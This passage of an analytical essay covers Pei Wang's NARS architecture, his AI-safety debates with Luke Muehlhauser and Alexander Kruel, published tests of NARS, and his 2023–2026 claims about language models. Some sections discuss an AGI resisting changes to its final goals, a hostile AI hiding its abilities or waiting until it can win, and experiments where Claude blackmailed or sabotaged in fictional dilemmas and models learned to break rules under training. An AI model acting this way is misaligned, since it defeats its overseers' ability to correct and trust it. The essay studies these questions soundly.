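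Wang relies partly on society to correct this. Elsewhere in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he describes how other members of a society encourage some of a system's goals and discourage others, so the system has to adjust to stay in the society. It also learns moral rules along with other social skills. This works on people because they need one another, but it would have less effect on a machine with enough resources to manage without us.

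### The exchange with Luke Muehlhauser

In April 2012 Wang debated these questions with Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which promoted Friendly AI. Their letters were published as *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012). Wang began by agreeing that, depending on what "AGI" meant, it was likely to arrive this century, might threaten humanity's existence, and would take careful effort to turn out well.

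Wang objected that Muehlhauser's conclusions were about a kind of AGI that nobody would build. Muehlhauser replied that he meant any system that could match or exceed people at using resources to achieve goals in virtually every domain, whether it resembled AIXI or worked under AIKR. Wang answered that few interesting conclusions could be drawn about such a broad category, and that what Muehlhauser had said about AIXI was hardly relevant to NARS. Muehlhauser then asked whether Wang really thought such a machine impossible, and whether human beings were close to a natural ceiling. Wang didn't reply, but in his 2019 article on definitions he grants that machines may well overtake us at solving problems. That is most of what Muehlhauser's argument requires, whether or not Wang would call such a machine intelligent.

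They also disagreed about whether capabilities research should slow down. Muehlhauser wanted safety research to go faster and capabilities research slower, so that the first superhuman AGI would be safe. Wang said that only actual research would show which kinds of AGI were possible, and that a ban based on imaginary risks would harm humanity as much as risky research. He thought more research on all the related topics would bring greater safety. Muehlhauser asked whether this held for every subject, including Ron Fouchier's work on altering the H5N1 bird flu virus, and whether scientists should vigorously study how to make that virus deadlier.

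Wang answered only that nobody had the evidence or arguments to ask others to slow down, and didn't discuss the virus. In *Safe Baby AGI* (2015), Bieger, Thórisson and Wang later compared AGI with nuclear energy, biological agents and genetic engineering, and said that researchers should develop it with caution. The comparison supports Muehlhauser's case as much as Wang's, because governments restrict work in all three fields.

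Muehlhauser conceded that Friendly AI looked impossible at present and might even be incoherent, but he thought it was worth studying because it might be the only way to secure a good future. In the most promising version he knew of, an AI would learn human values and then work out what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wished to be. Wang replied that experience would change the AI's goals whatever its makers implanted, that people hardly ever agree on what they want, and that an ignorant AI could do damage even with goals that everyone endorsed. He added that building the system on logic or probability theory wouldn't help, because people can prove theorems but not predictions about the world. His point about disagreement is fair, but it applies equally to education, since a teacher also has to decide what to teach.

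Wang said that a theory of education for AGI would come mostly from working with "baby AGIs", so nobody could make an AGI safe before knowing how to build one. Muehlhauser sent him a list of open problems and said that most of them didn't require an AGI. One was to find out what human beings want. Wang never responded to the list. Bieger and colleagues repeat that safety researchers need running systems to study, but they don't explain why finding out what people want has to wait for one.

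The last disagreement was over *final* goals, which an agent wants for their own sake. Muehlhauser accepted that experience would change an AGI's *instrumental* goals, which it wants only as means to other goals. But he quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that an agent has a reason to protect its final goals from change, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. For example, someone devoted to saving a forest would refuse a pill that made them stop caring about trees. Muehlhauser added that people who knew a very capable machine's final goal could predict that the machine would achieve it, even if they couldn't predict how. The next day, Wang ended the discussion, writing that they had both made their beliefs clear.

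Wang's papers contain a partial answer. He classifies goals by where they come from, while Bostrom classifies them by why the agent wants them. Goal alienation connects the two classifications, because a goal derived as a means can become one the system pursues for its own sake. A NARS could therefore acquire new final goals without deciding to, and might not notice until they outweighed the old ones. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) also allows for exceptions. An agent may simplify its final goals if part of them takes too much storage or processing, which could easily happen under AIKR, and Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their values drift.

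All this explains why a system might fail to preserve its goals, but it doesn't show that the system wouldn't try. An attempt becomes more likely to succeed as the system learns more about itself. Wang has his own reason to worry about this, because an AGI that wanted to keep its goals would have an incentive to resist any lesson meant to change them.

### Aeroplanes, babies and the case for stopping

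Alexander Kruel, a contributor to LessWrong, the online forum Yudkowsky founded, had asked Wang similar questions for a series of interviews with AI researchers, and published the answers in January 2012. Kruel asked how likely an AI as good as a human professional at science and programming was to make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or less than five years. Wang said that every version of this scenario rested on wrong or unsupported assumptions, though he didn't list them. He expected AI to become more and more capable without becoming completely uncontrollable or incomprehensible.

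Kruel also asked how important it was to make such an AI provably friendly before building it. Wang compared this to asking the Wright brothers for a provably safe aeroplane, or asking parents for proof that their baby would grow up to be ethical. When Kruel asked for the probability of human extinction, Wang declined to give one. He accepted that AI could lead to extinction, but said that physics, chemistry and biology could too, and asked whether our species would have done better without fire.

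The aeroplane is a good argument against demanding proof, since people fly every day and nobody has ever proved that an aeroplane is safe. But passengers do expect evidence of safety, and regulators require a great deal of it before an airline can carry them. The Wrights' history also counts partly against Wang. They learned by experiment, as he recommends, but they spent three seasons learning to control gliders before they fitted an engine, and working on control before power is roughly the order that Muehlhauser wanted. The possible harm was also limited, because a crash in 1903 could have killed only the people nearby, whereas the concern about AI is harm on a much larger scale.

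One reader of the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* replied to the baby analogy that we are terrible at educating children, who routinely grow up to be awful people. An AGI would also lack the familiar drives and physical limits that make most adults fairly predictable. Another reader answered that children on average become average people, not mass murderers. A third asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power. The analogy also leaves out advantages that the makers of an AGI would have over parents. They could monitor its thoughts, raise it in a virtual world and build on the versions that turned out well. So the analogy shows only that upbringing matters but can't guarantee the result, and it is little help in judging how risky an AGI project would be.

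The reader who complained about children added that if nobody can make AGI safe, that may be a reason not to spend money on safety research, but it is also a reason not to build AGI. Wang's general answer is that every significant action has unforeseen consequences, so a demand for guaranteed safety would stop us from doing anything. He is right, so the lack of a guarantee can't settle the matter by itself. The decision depends on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. Wang told Kruel that it made little sense to talk about the probability, yet he told Muehlhauser that a ban would do at least as much harm as risky research. He can't support that comparison without some estimate of the risk. Another reader doubted that anyone could cut funding widely enough to halt progress around the world. If so, a ban may be impractical, but it doesn't follow that building AGI is wise.

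### Education in place of design

In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang describes education as choosing part of a system's experience in order to shape its goals, beliefs and actions. Every NARS would have the same fixed core of rules and control routines, plus whatever senses and tools its makers attached. Its memory could start empty or contain some initial goals, which might resemble Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. A tutor would then control its experience until it was mature enough to explore on its own. Wang considers the core morally neutral because it works equally well with any goals, so he says people can't design an AI to be friendly and have to teach it instead.

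Bieger and colleagues think the makers of any practical AGI could do this safely, because it would start out like a baby, with little knowledge and only the resources they gave it. At this stage it couldn't persuade its makers to release it or hide how clever it was, and they could easily tell if it began to improve itself radically or gather resources. Even the most extreme forecasts don't have an AI going from harmless to threatening in a single step, so its makers would have a chance to intervene.

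Bieger and colleagues also doubt that a fallible AI that has to balance many goals would decide to destroy humanity. It might see people as valuable partners. It would also know that it could fail, and that a more powerful AI might be watching.

These are good reasons to begin with small systems and observe them closely, but they become weaker as the system grows. Fear of failure restrains an AI only while it thinks it might lose, and gives a hostile one a reason to wait until it expects to win. Wang's book also says that once one system has been educated, its makers can copy its memory into the next. Later AGIs could then start out already educated, with any mistakes in the original education copied too.

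### A button that hurts

A teacher also depends on the core working properly, and in Xu's example of the button it doesn't. NARS programmers commonly express "avoid being hurt" as the goal "not hurt". Suppose a system has this goal and two beliefs about a button, both with a confidence of 0.99. The first is that pressing the button while a light is on leads to hurt, with a frequency of 0.7. The second is that pressing it in general leads to "not hurt", with a frequency of 0.9. A sensible agent would not press the button when the light was on and would have no need to press it at other times.

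The system instead looks for something that leads to "not hurt", finds that pressing usually does, and derives a goal to press the button. When the light comes on, its other belief gives it a reason not to press. But that reason comes from a frequency of 0.7, lower than the 0.9 behind the reason to press, so the system may press the button just when doing so is likely to hurt it. Xu worked this out on paper and didn't observe it in a running system.

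The mistake is to treat avoiding an event as the same as pursuing its absence. Most car journeys end without a crash, but avoiding a crash isn't the reason people drive. Xu therefore adds a separate category, the *anti-goal*, for events the system should avoid. If hurt is an anti-goal and pressing leads to hurt, then pressing becomes an anti-goal too. The system gets a reason to press only if it learns that pressing *prevents* hurt, which requires comparing the two cases and finding that hurt follows when it doesn't press but not when it does.

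Xu tried the new rules in four simple situations. Depending on the situation, the right choice was to press for food, to press to prevent hurt, to hold back to avoid hurt, or to hold back so that food would keep coming. A small program chose at random whether to press for 80 cycles, then acted for another 80 on the goals it had derived. It made the right choice each time. However, none of the situations recreates the conflict between the beliefs at 0.7 and 0.9, and Xu says the aim was not to evaluate a full-scale system.

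More experience with the button would not have corrected the original fault, because both beliefs are already well supported and further trials would barely change their frequencies. A teacher could forbid the system to press this button when the light is on, but the same inference would cause trouble with the next button. Wang's theory allows for this, since he says in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that education usually can't make up for an innate defect in a system's intelligence.

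Design therefore matters more to safety than Wang's remark about teaching friendliness implies. Bad rules for avoidance can make good teaching fail, though good rules alone won't make a system friendly. Xu found the fault without an AGI to observe, which supports Muehlhauser in the argument over the order of research. But Xu needed a precise design to examine, which supports Wang.

Experiments on language models also provide some evidence about teaching good conduct. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested versions of Anthropic's Claude in fictional dilemmas where the AI could get its way through acts such as blackmail or sabotage. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also discussed its ethics and values brought the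 rate down to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised a *user* facing an ethical dilemma, worked as well. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the researchers found that improvements of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning. These results support Wang's belief that good conduct can be taught, but he means something different by education. The researchers adjusted the model until it reproduced text they had chosen, which resembles the method Wang contrasts with education, where engineers impose the desired outputs on a module until it converges. The system he has in mind would interpret its lessons in light of its own goals and keep forming new goals after its education ended. Later training can also work against earlier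 lessons. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that models trained to follow a set of rules still learned to break them when further training rewarded it. Some of the earlier training survived, but giving the models reasons for the rules made little difference.

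## Tests of NARS, and Wang's claims against AI in 2026

NARS has several implementations. The main research version, OpenNARS, is written in Java and is now called OpenNARS for Research. In 2020 Patrick Hammer of Temple University and Tony Lofthouse of the British firm Reasoning Systems introduced OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), a version meant for practical use. Researchers have used ONA in several of the published tests.

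In *'OpenNARS for Applications'* (ONA), Hammer and Lofthouse explain that not every idea in the older program was finished, and that applications needed the parts that worked reliably. They also changed how the system chooses what to reason about. ONA keeps a queue of events, takes those with the highest priority, and combines them with beliefs from the concepts most active at that moment, whereas the older program picked concepts by weighted random choice. Priorities fall with time and use, so the system recovers after a busy spell. To learn what its actions do, ONA first tries them at random, which Hammer and Lofthouse call "motor babbling". It then forms beliefs such as "in this situation, pushing left leads to that result" and counts failed predictions as evidence against them.

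In one test, a neural network recognised drawn shapes and passed descriptions of them to ONA, which had to answer questions such as what was to the left of the unfilled circle. ONA answered 80% of the questions correctly within 50 inference steps. An ordinary database could look up such answers, so the test mainly shows that ONA can take in information and answer questions in real time.

Other researchers at Temple have extended the system. Xiang Li worked with Wang and Hammer on its treatment of emotion and the self. Mina Gabriel, Tangrui Li, Christian Hahm and Peter Isaev have worked on combining Wang's logic with language models. Isaev and Hammer built one such system, called NARS-GPT.

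### Balancing a pole with the controls reversed

Q-learning is a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to act. A Q-learner estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation, and corrects the estimate after every attempt. Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format*, compared ONA with a Q-learner and three other reinforcement learners. The task was to keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. An attempt ended when the pole tilted by more than 12 degrees or the cart moved more than 2.4 metres from the centre. To succeed, a learner had to average about four seconds per attempt over 100 consecutive attempts. The experimenters then swapped the left and right commands, let the learner retrain, and swapped them back.

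Every learner did much worse when the controls changed. According to Eberding and colleagues, only ONA did about as well after the controls returned to normal as it had at first. This would fit how NARS pools evidence, since experience with reversed controls adds to its earlier experience without erasing it.

The comparison was uneven, however. ONA had only five runs, while most of the others had 30, and it had an extra action, not pushing at all. The experimenters also divided each of its inputs into four ranges, with boundaries close to the balanced position, which gave it some information about where precision mattered. In discussing the results, they add that the Q-learner and a related algorithm reached the success condition faster after every reversal, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that only ONA kept what it had learned.

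A group in Stockholm later compared ONA with Q-learning on a wider range of tasks. The work began as a course project, which Beikmohammadi (2022), in *NARS vs. Reinforcement learning*, presented as a test of whether NARS could replace reinforcement learning. Beikmohammadi and Magnússon (2023), in *Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning*, found ONA competitive in environments of varying difficulty, particularly where the same action can have different results. They thank Hammer for advice and proofreading, so ONA had expert help. But Q-learning dates from around 1990, so matching it is little evidence of how NARS compares with the AI of the 2020s.

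### Shop shelves and useless inferences

Engineers at Cisco tried NARS on jobs closer to everyday business. In *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice* (2021), Latapie, Kilic and colleagues, including Wang, mention an earlier "smart city" project in which software tracked objects in street video and NARS reasoned about them without any initial training. They give no accuracy figures for this project, but they do for a later test on shop shelves.

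In the shop test, image-processing software reduced a photograph of the shelves to rectangles, and NARS had to classify each rectangle as a product, a shelf or something else. It had four rules, for example that a rectangle aligned with a shelf can be a shelf too. One scene contained 152 rectangles, 107 of them products. Describing the rectangles took 1,478 lines of Narsese, the formal language of NARS.

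Given all this at once, NARS classified only 46% of the rectangles correctly. Calling every rectangle a product would have been correct for 70% of them in that scene. The engineers then added a routine that started from the largest rectangle, worked through its neighbours, and gave the reasoner one small region at a time. The regions overlapped, and when NARS classified the same rectangle differently in two of them, the framework kept the answer with the higher frequency and confidence. Accuracy rose to 95%, and the system needed no retraining when the camera angle or the products changed. That is an advantage, although Latapie and colleagues didn't test a rival system on the same shelves.

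The 46% is a more important result for Wang's theory. Priorities in NARS are supposed to direct its attention to what matters, but here the engineers had to use a separate routine to do much of this. They needed it because 1,478 statements can be paired in more than a million ways, even before the system draws any conclusions. NARS combines only statements that share a term, but many statements describing one set of shelves do. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of statements, so success on a small problem is weak evidence about a larger one.

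Funakoshi, a computer scientist at the Tokyo Institute of Technology from outside Wang's circle, makes the same criticism in *Non-Axiomatic Term Logic* (2022). Funakoshi admires the logic but calls NARS's algorithm "very naive", because it has trouble eliminating useless inferences and reaching significant results in time. Funakoshi suggests using reinforcement learning to teach the reasoner which statements and rules to choose. The paper includes no experiment, and Funakoshi's own alternative existed only as a theory, but the shop test supports the criticism.

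NARS also served as the reasoning part of a warning system for drivers of emergency vehicles. Yun, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Neurosymbolic hybrid approach to driver collision warning*, tested the system in a driving simulator. In one scene, it gave a warning 2.7 seconds before a weaving car hit an emergency vehicle parked on the shoulder of a motorway. Most of the paper's numbers measure how well the neural network and the sensors detected vehicles. Yun and colleagues don't report how often the system gave false alarms, or whether a simple rule about approaching cars would have worked as well as NARS.

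### A thousand problems in Narsese

In April 2026, Gabriel and Wang published a set of 1,000 reasoning problems in *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*. Each problem gives facts and rules in English, along with a claim to be judged true, false or uncertain. In one example, Jasiah values creativity and loves drawings, and anyone who does both is artistic. The claim that Jasiah is not innovative is uncertain, because nothing connects these facts with innovation. The set has 400 easy problems that take one or two steps of reasoning, 300 of medium difficulty, and 300 hard ones that take six to nine.

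A program translates the standard-logic version of each problem into Narsese. ONA then runs for 20 inference cycles before it receives the question. An answer with a frequency of at least 0.50 counts as "true", and one with a frequency of 0.05 or less counts as "false". Anything in between, or no answer, counts as "uncertain".

This doesn't test NARS, because Gabriel and Wang kept a problem only if ONA gave the right answer. ONA's score on the finished set is therefore perfect by construction, and they don't say how many problems they discarded. Under the rule about missing answers, a reasoner that runs out of time also gets every "uncertain" problem right. The translation sometimes changes what a sentence means. It turns "if A, then B or C" into two rules, "if A, then B" and "if A, then C", so a reasoner would conclude that a man who is in either the kitchen or the garden is in both. Gabriel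 and Wang acknowledge that their translator makes some statements stronger than the originals.

The set is meant for testing and training language models. A model has to turn English into Narsese that leads ONA to the right answer, which is harder than guessing one of three labels. Gabriel and Wang also trained Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, to choose the label directly. They call its behaviour encouraging but don't report its accuracy.

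### One mechanism or many modules

Many designers of general AI connect separate modules for vision, memory, planning and language, but Wang wants a single process to do all the reasoning and learning. *Self in NARS, an AGI System* (Wang, Li and Hammer, 2018) argues that planning, learning and decision-making can all be treated as kinds of reasoning. The system can then combine them freely when it meets an unfamiliar problem, whereas separate modules can exchange only what their designers arranged for.

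In practice the NARS projects rely heavily on modules. Neural networks handled vision in the driving simulator, and ONA itself separates reasoning about action from reasoning about categories. Wang could fairly answer that everything still passes through one logic, and that NARS uses a camera or a neural network as a tool, as a person uses binoculars. But the case for a single mechanism is still mostly theoretical, because these tools have done much of the processing in the published applications, and the shop test went badly until the engineers limited what the central reasoner received.

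Wang treats words like any other terms, which take their meaning from experience, so in principle NARS can learn a language as it learns anything else. In the published work, though, people or other programs usually write the Narsese, and NARS-GPT uses a language model to handle English.

NARS doesn't need a humanlike body either, only operations it can carry out and some input that results from them. A robot might raise an arm, while a program without a robot would still have *mental operations*, such as directing attention to a concept or lowering its confidence in a belief. The system starts with a built-in term, SELF, whose meaning at first consists of these operations: "I am whatever I can do and feel." Experience then adds beliefs about the system's parts, appearance and place in society. Wang and colleagues put no limit on how far this self-image may change, so over a long life a NARS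 might become unrecognisable.

In their account of emotion, NARS compares the actual situation with the desired one for each event. Its satisfaction is how close the two are, on a scale from 0 to 1. A running total serves as a rough measure of happiness and affects how the system divides its time. NARS can also turn these values into statements and reason about them, so it could form a concept such as regret by combining dissatisfaction with the beliefs that the event is past and that its own actions caused it.

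Wang and colleagues say they have implemented these mechanisms "in a preliminary form". The software includes the satisfaction values and some of the operations that report them, but the rich self-concept that develops over a lifetime is a proposal. Wang took up consciousness in a 2020 article, *A Constructive Explanation of Consciousness*, but the 2018 paper already calls emotional values "subconscious" when they affect processing without being available to reasoning, and "conscious" when reasoning can use them. This clearly distinguishes two kinds of information in a program, but it doesn't establish whether the program has subjective experience.

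### What Wang said about ChatGPT

In 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, Wang published an essay in Chinese whose English version is called *Will ChatGPT and its successors be Artificial General Intelligence?* His answer was no. He wrote that a language model summarises how people use words, and when its training material doesn't cover a question, it gives whatever answer is statistically closest. He therefore thought it was "probably not useful" for solving problems beyond the current human consensus, and had few effective ways to expand knowledge.

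He also denied that ChatGPT could really reason. Logic depends on the form of statements, not their content, so anyone who can infer "A is C" from "A is B" and "B is C" can do so whatever A, B and C stand for. ChatGPT reasoned well in some cases and badly in others, and the difference often reflected the amount of training data. Wang concluded that it only imitated the way people speak.

The argument would also count against people, who are uneven in the same way. Far more people solve Wason's card puzzle when the rule is about the legal drinking age than when it is about vowels and even numbers, but we don't usually say that they are imitating reasoning. NARS is uneven too, since its conclusions depend on what it has recently processed.

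The claim about human consensus was a prediction that failed. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computer scientists had relied on this hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with a computer-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, in the same month. An internal version of its language model Claude had found the core algorithm with no human input. The model could not have got this result by repeating the consensus, because the consensus was wrong.

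Wang qualified his claim with "probably", and he was describing systems that learned mainly from text and from human trainers' reactions to their replies. Developers have since trained models extensively on problems whose answers a computer can check. This training rewards a correct answer even if no person has given it before. Wang may have been right about what imitation alone can do, but the essay's title includes ChatGPT's successors, and he expected the limit to apply to them too.

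His more recent statements are milder, but some soon became outdated. *PCRLLM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) still says that language models jump from premises to conclusions without following explicit rules, though it doesn't call this wrong in itself. It proposes making a model write out each step in Wang's logic, with the premises and rule used, so that a program can check it. The mathematical proofs of 2026 used the same basic method with a different logic. In April 2026 Gabriel and Wang wrote that language models "remain unreliable" when reasoning requires explicit symbolic structure and many steps. Within months, models were writing long proofs in a formal language that a computer checked and accepted. The statement may still be true of weaker models, but not of the best ones.

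Wang hasn't rejected language models altogether. His 2023 essay suggests that NARS could use one as a source of knowledge and a way of communicating, as long as it didn't treat the model's output as fully reliable. Owl Byte's *Exploring Artificial General Intelligence with Professor Pei Wang*, a Temple podcast, also presents the two approaches as complementary, and points out that NARS doesn't need huge datasets or enormous computing power. The tests so far have needed neither, but their tasks were very small.

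Mathematical success can't refute Wang's claim that a language model isn't an intelligent system, because the claim isn't about what a system can achieve. For the same reason, it didn't help his readers predict what language models were about to do. On his account, a language model tries to speak as people do, whereas an intelligent system uses language to pursue its own needs and speaks from its own point of view. This follows from his definition of intelligence as adaptation. He has kept that definition, which is reflected in the title of his 2026 Chinese book, *Intelligence Theory: The Logic of Adaptation*.

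### His dates for human-level AI

In his 2012 interview with Alexander Kruel, Wang also estimated when AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. He put the chance very roughly at 10% by 2020, 50% by 2030 and 90% by 2050. He used "roughly as good" to mean that the AI would process information by roughly the same principles as people. He said its behaviour and abilities might be quite different, because its body, experience and motives would differ from a person's.

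Kruel was asking about ability, and on that reading the forecast has held up well. By late 2026 AI was solving problems that had defeated the best mathematicians, and a 50% chance by 2030 looks cautious, if anything. On Wang's own reading, someone would have to show that a machine thinks by human principles, and a list of achievements can't show that. He denies that language models think this way. NARS is the obvious candidate, but its published tests are far from human-level science or engineering.

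Kruel also asked whether AI would ever overwhelmingly outperform people at academic research. Wang said that it wouldn't do so in all activities, and that people would always do some tasks better. This is probably true in 2026, but it is a very weak claim, because a single task would make it true even if machines surpassed us at everything that gives a person or a company power.

### The AGI Society's report

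In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither defined AGI. The AGI Society, which is linked to the conference and journal that Wang helped establish, responded with a report, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It says there is no generally accepted test for AGI and compares Astra's results with tests researchers have proposed, from Turing's imitation game to measures of how long a task an AI can complete by itself.

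The report's discussion of these proposals omits Wang's definition, understandably, because he offers a principle for building a mind and no score that a system could reach. The AGI Society also mentions a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that a more capable internal model produced the proof and that Astra then helped to formalise and verify it, but the report notes that the proof still needs independent scrutiny. The report also warns against crediting one system with the work of several. Wang would accept this point, since for him intelligence belongs to a single system with its own history.

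One test in the report, ARC-AGI-3, comes close to what Wang means by adaptation. A system enters an unfamiliar game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model kept notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans, and developed a compact algebraic notation for them.

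This is hard to describe as repeating what people say, because Astra changed its behaviour in response to new experience, with limited information. The jump in its score shows how much it depended on remembering that experience. Wang could object that such learning may last only as long as the notes do, while a NARS would carry it into everything it did afterwards. He could also say that counting actions is not the same as imposing a deadline. Both objections are reasonable, and researchers could test them by giving a model a long series of different games under time pressure and checking whether what it learned in the first still helped, or got in the way, in the hundredth.
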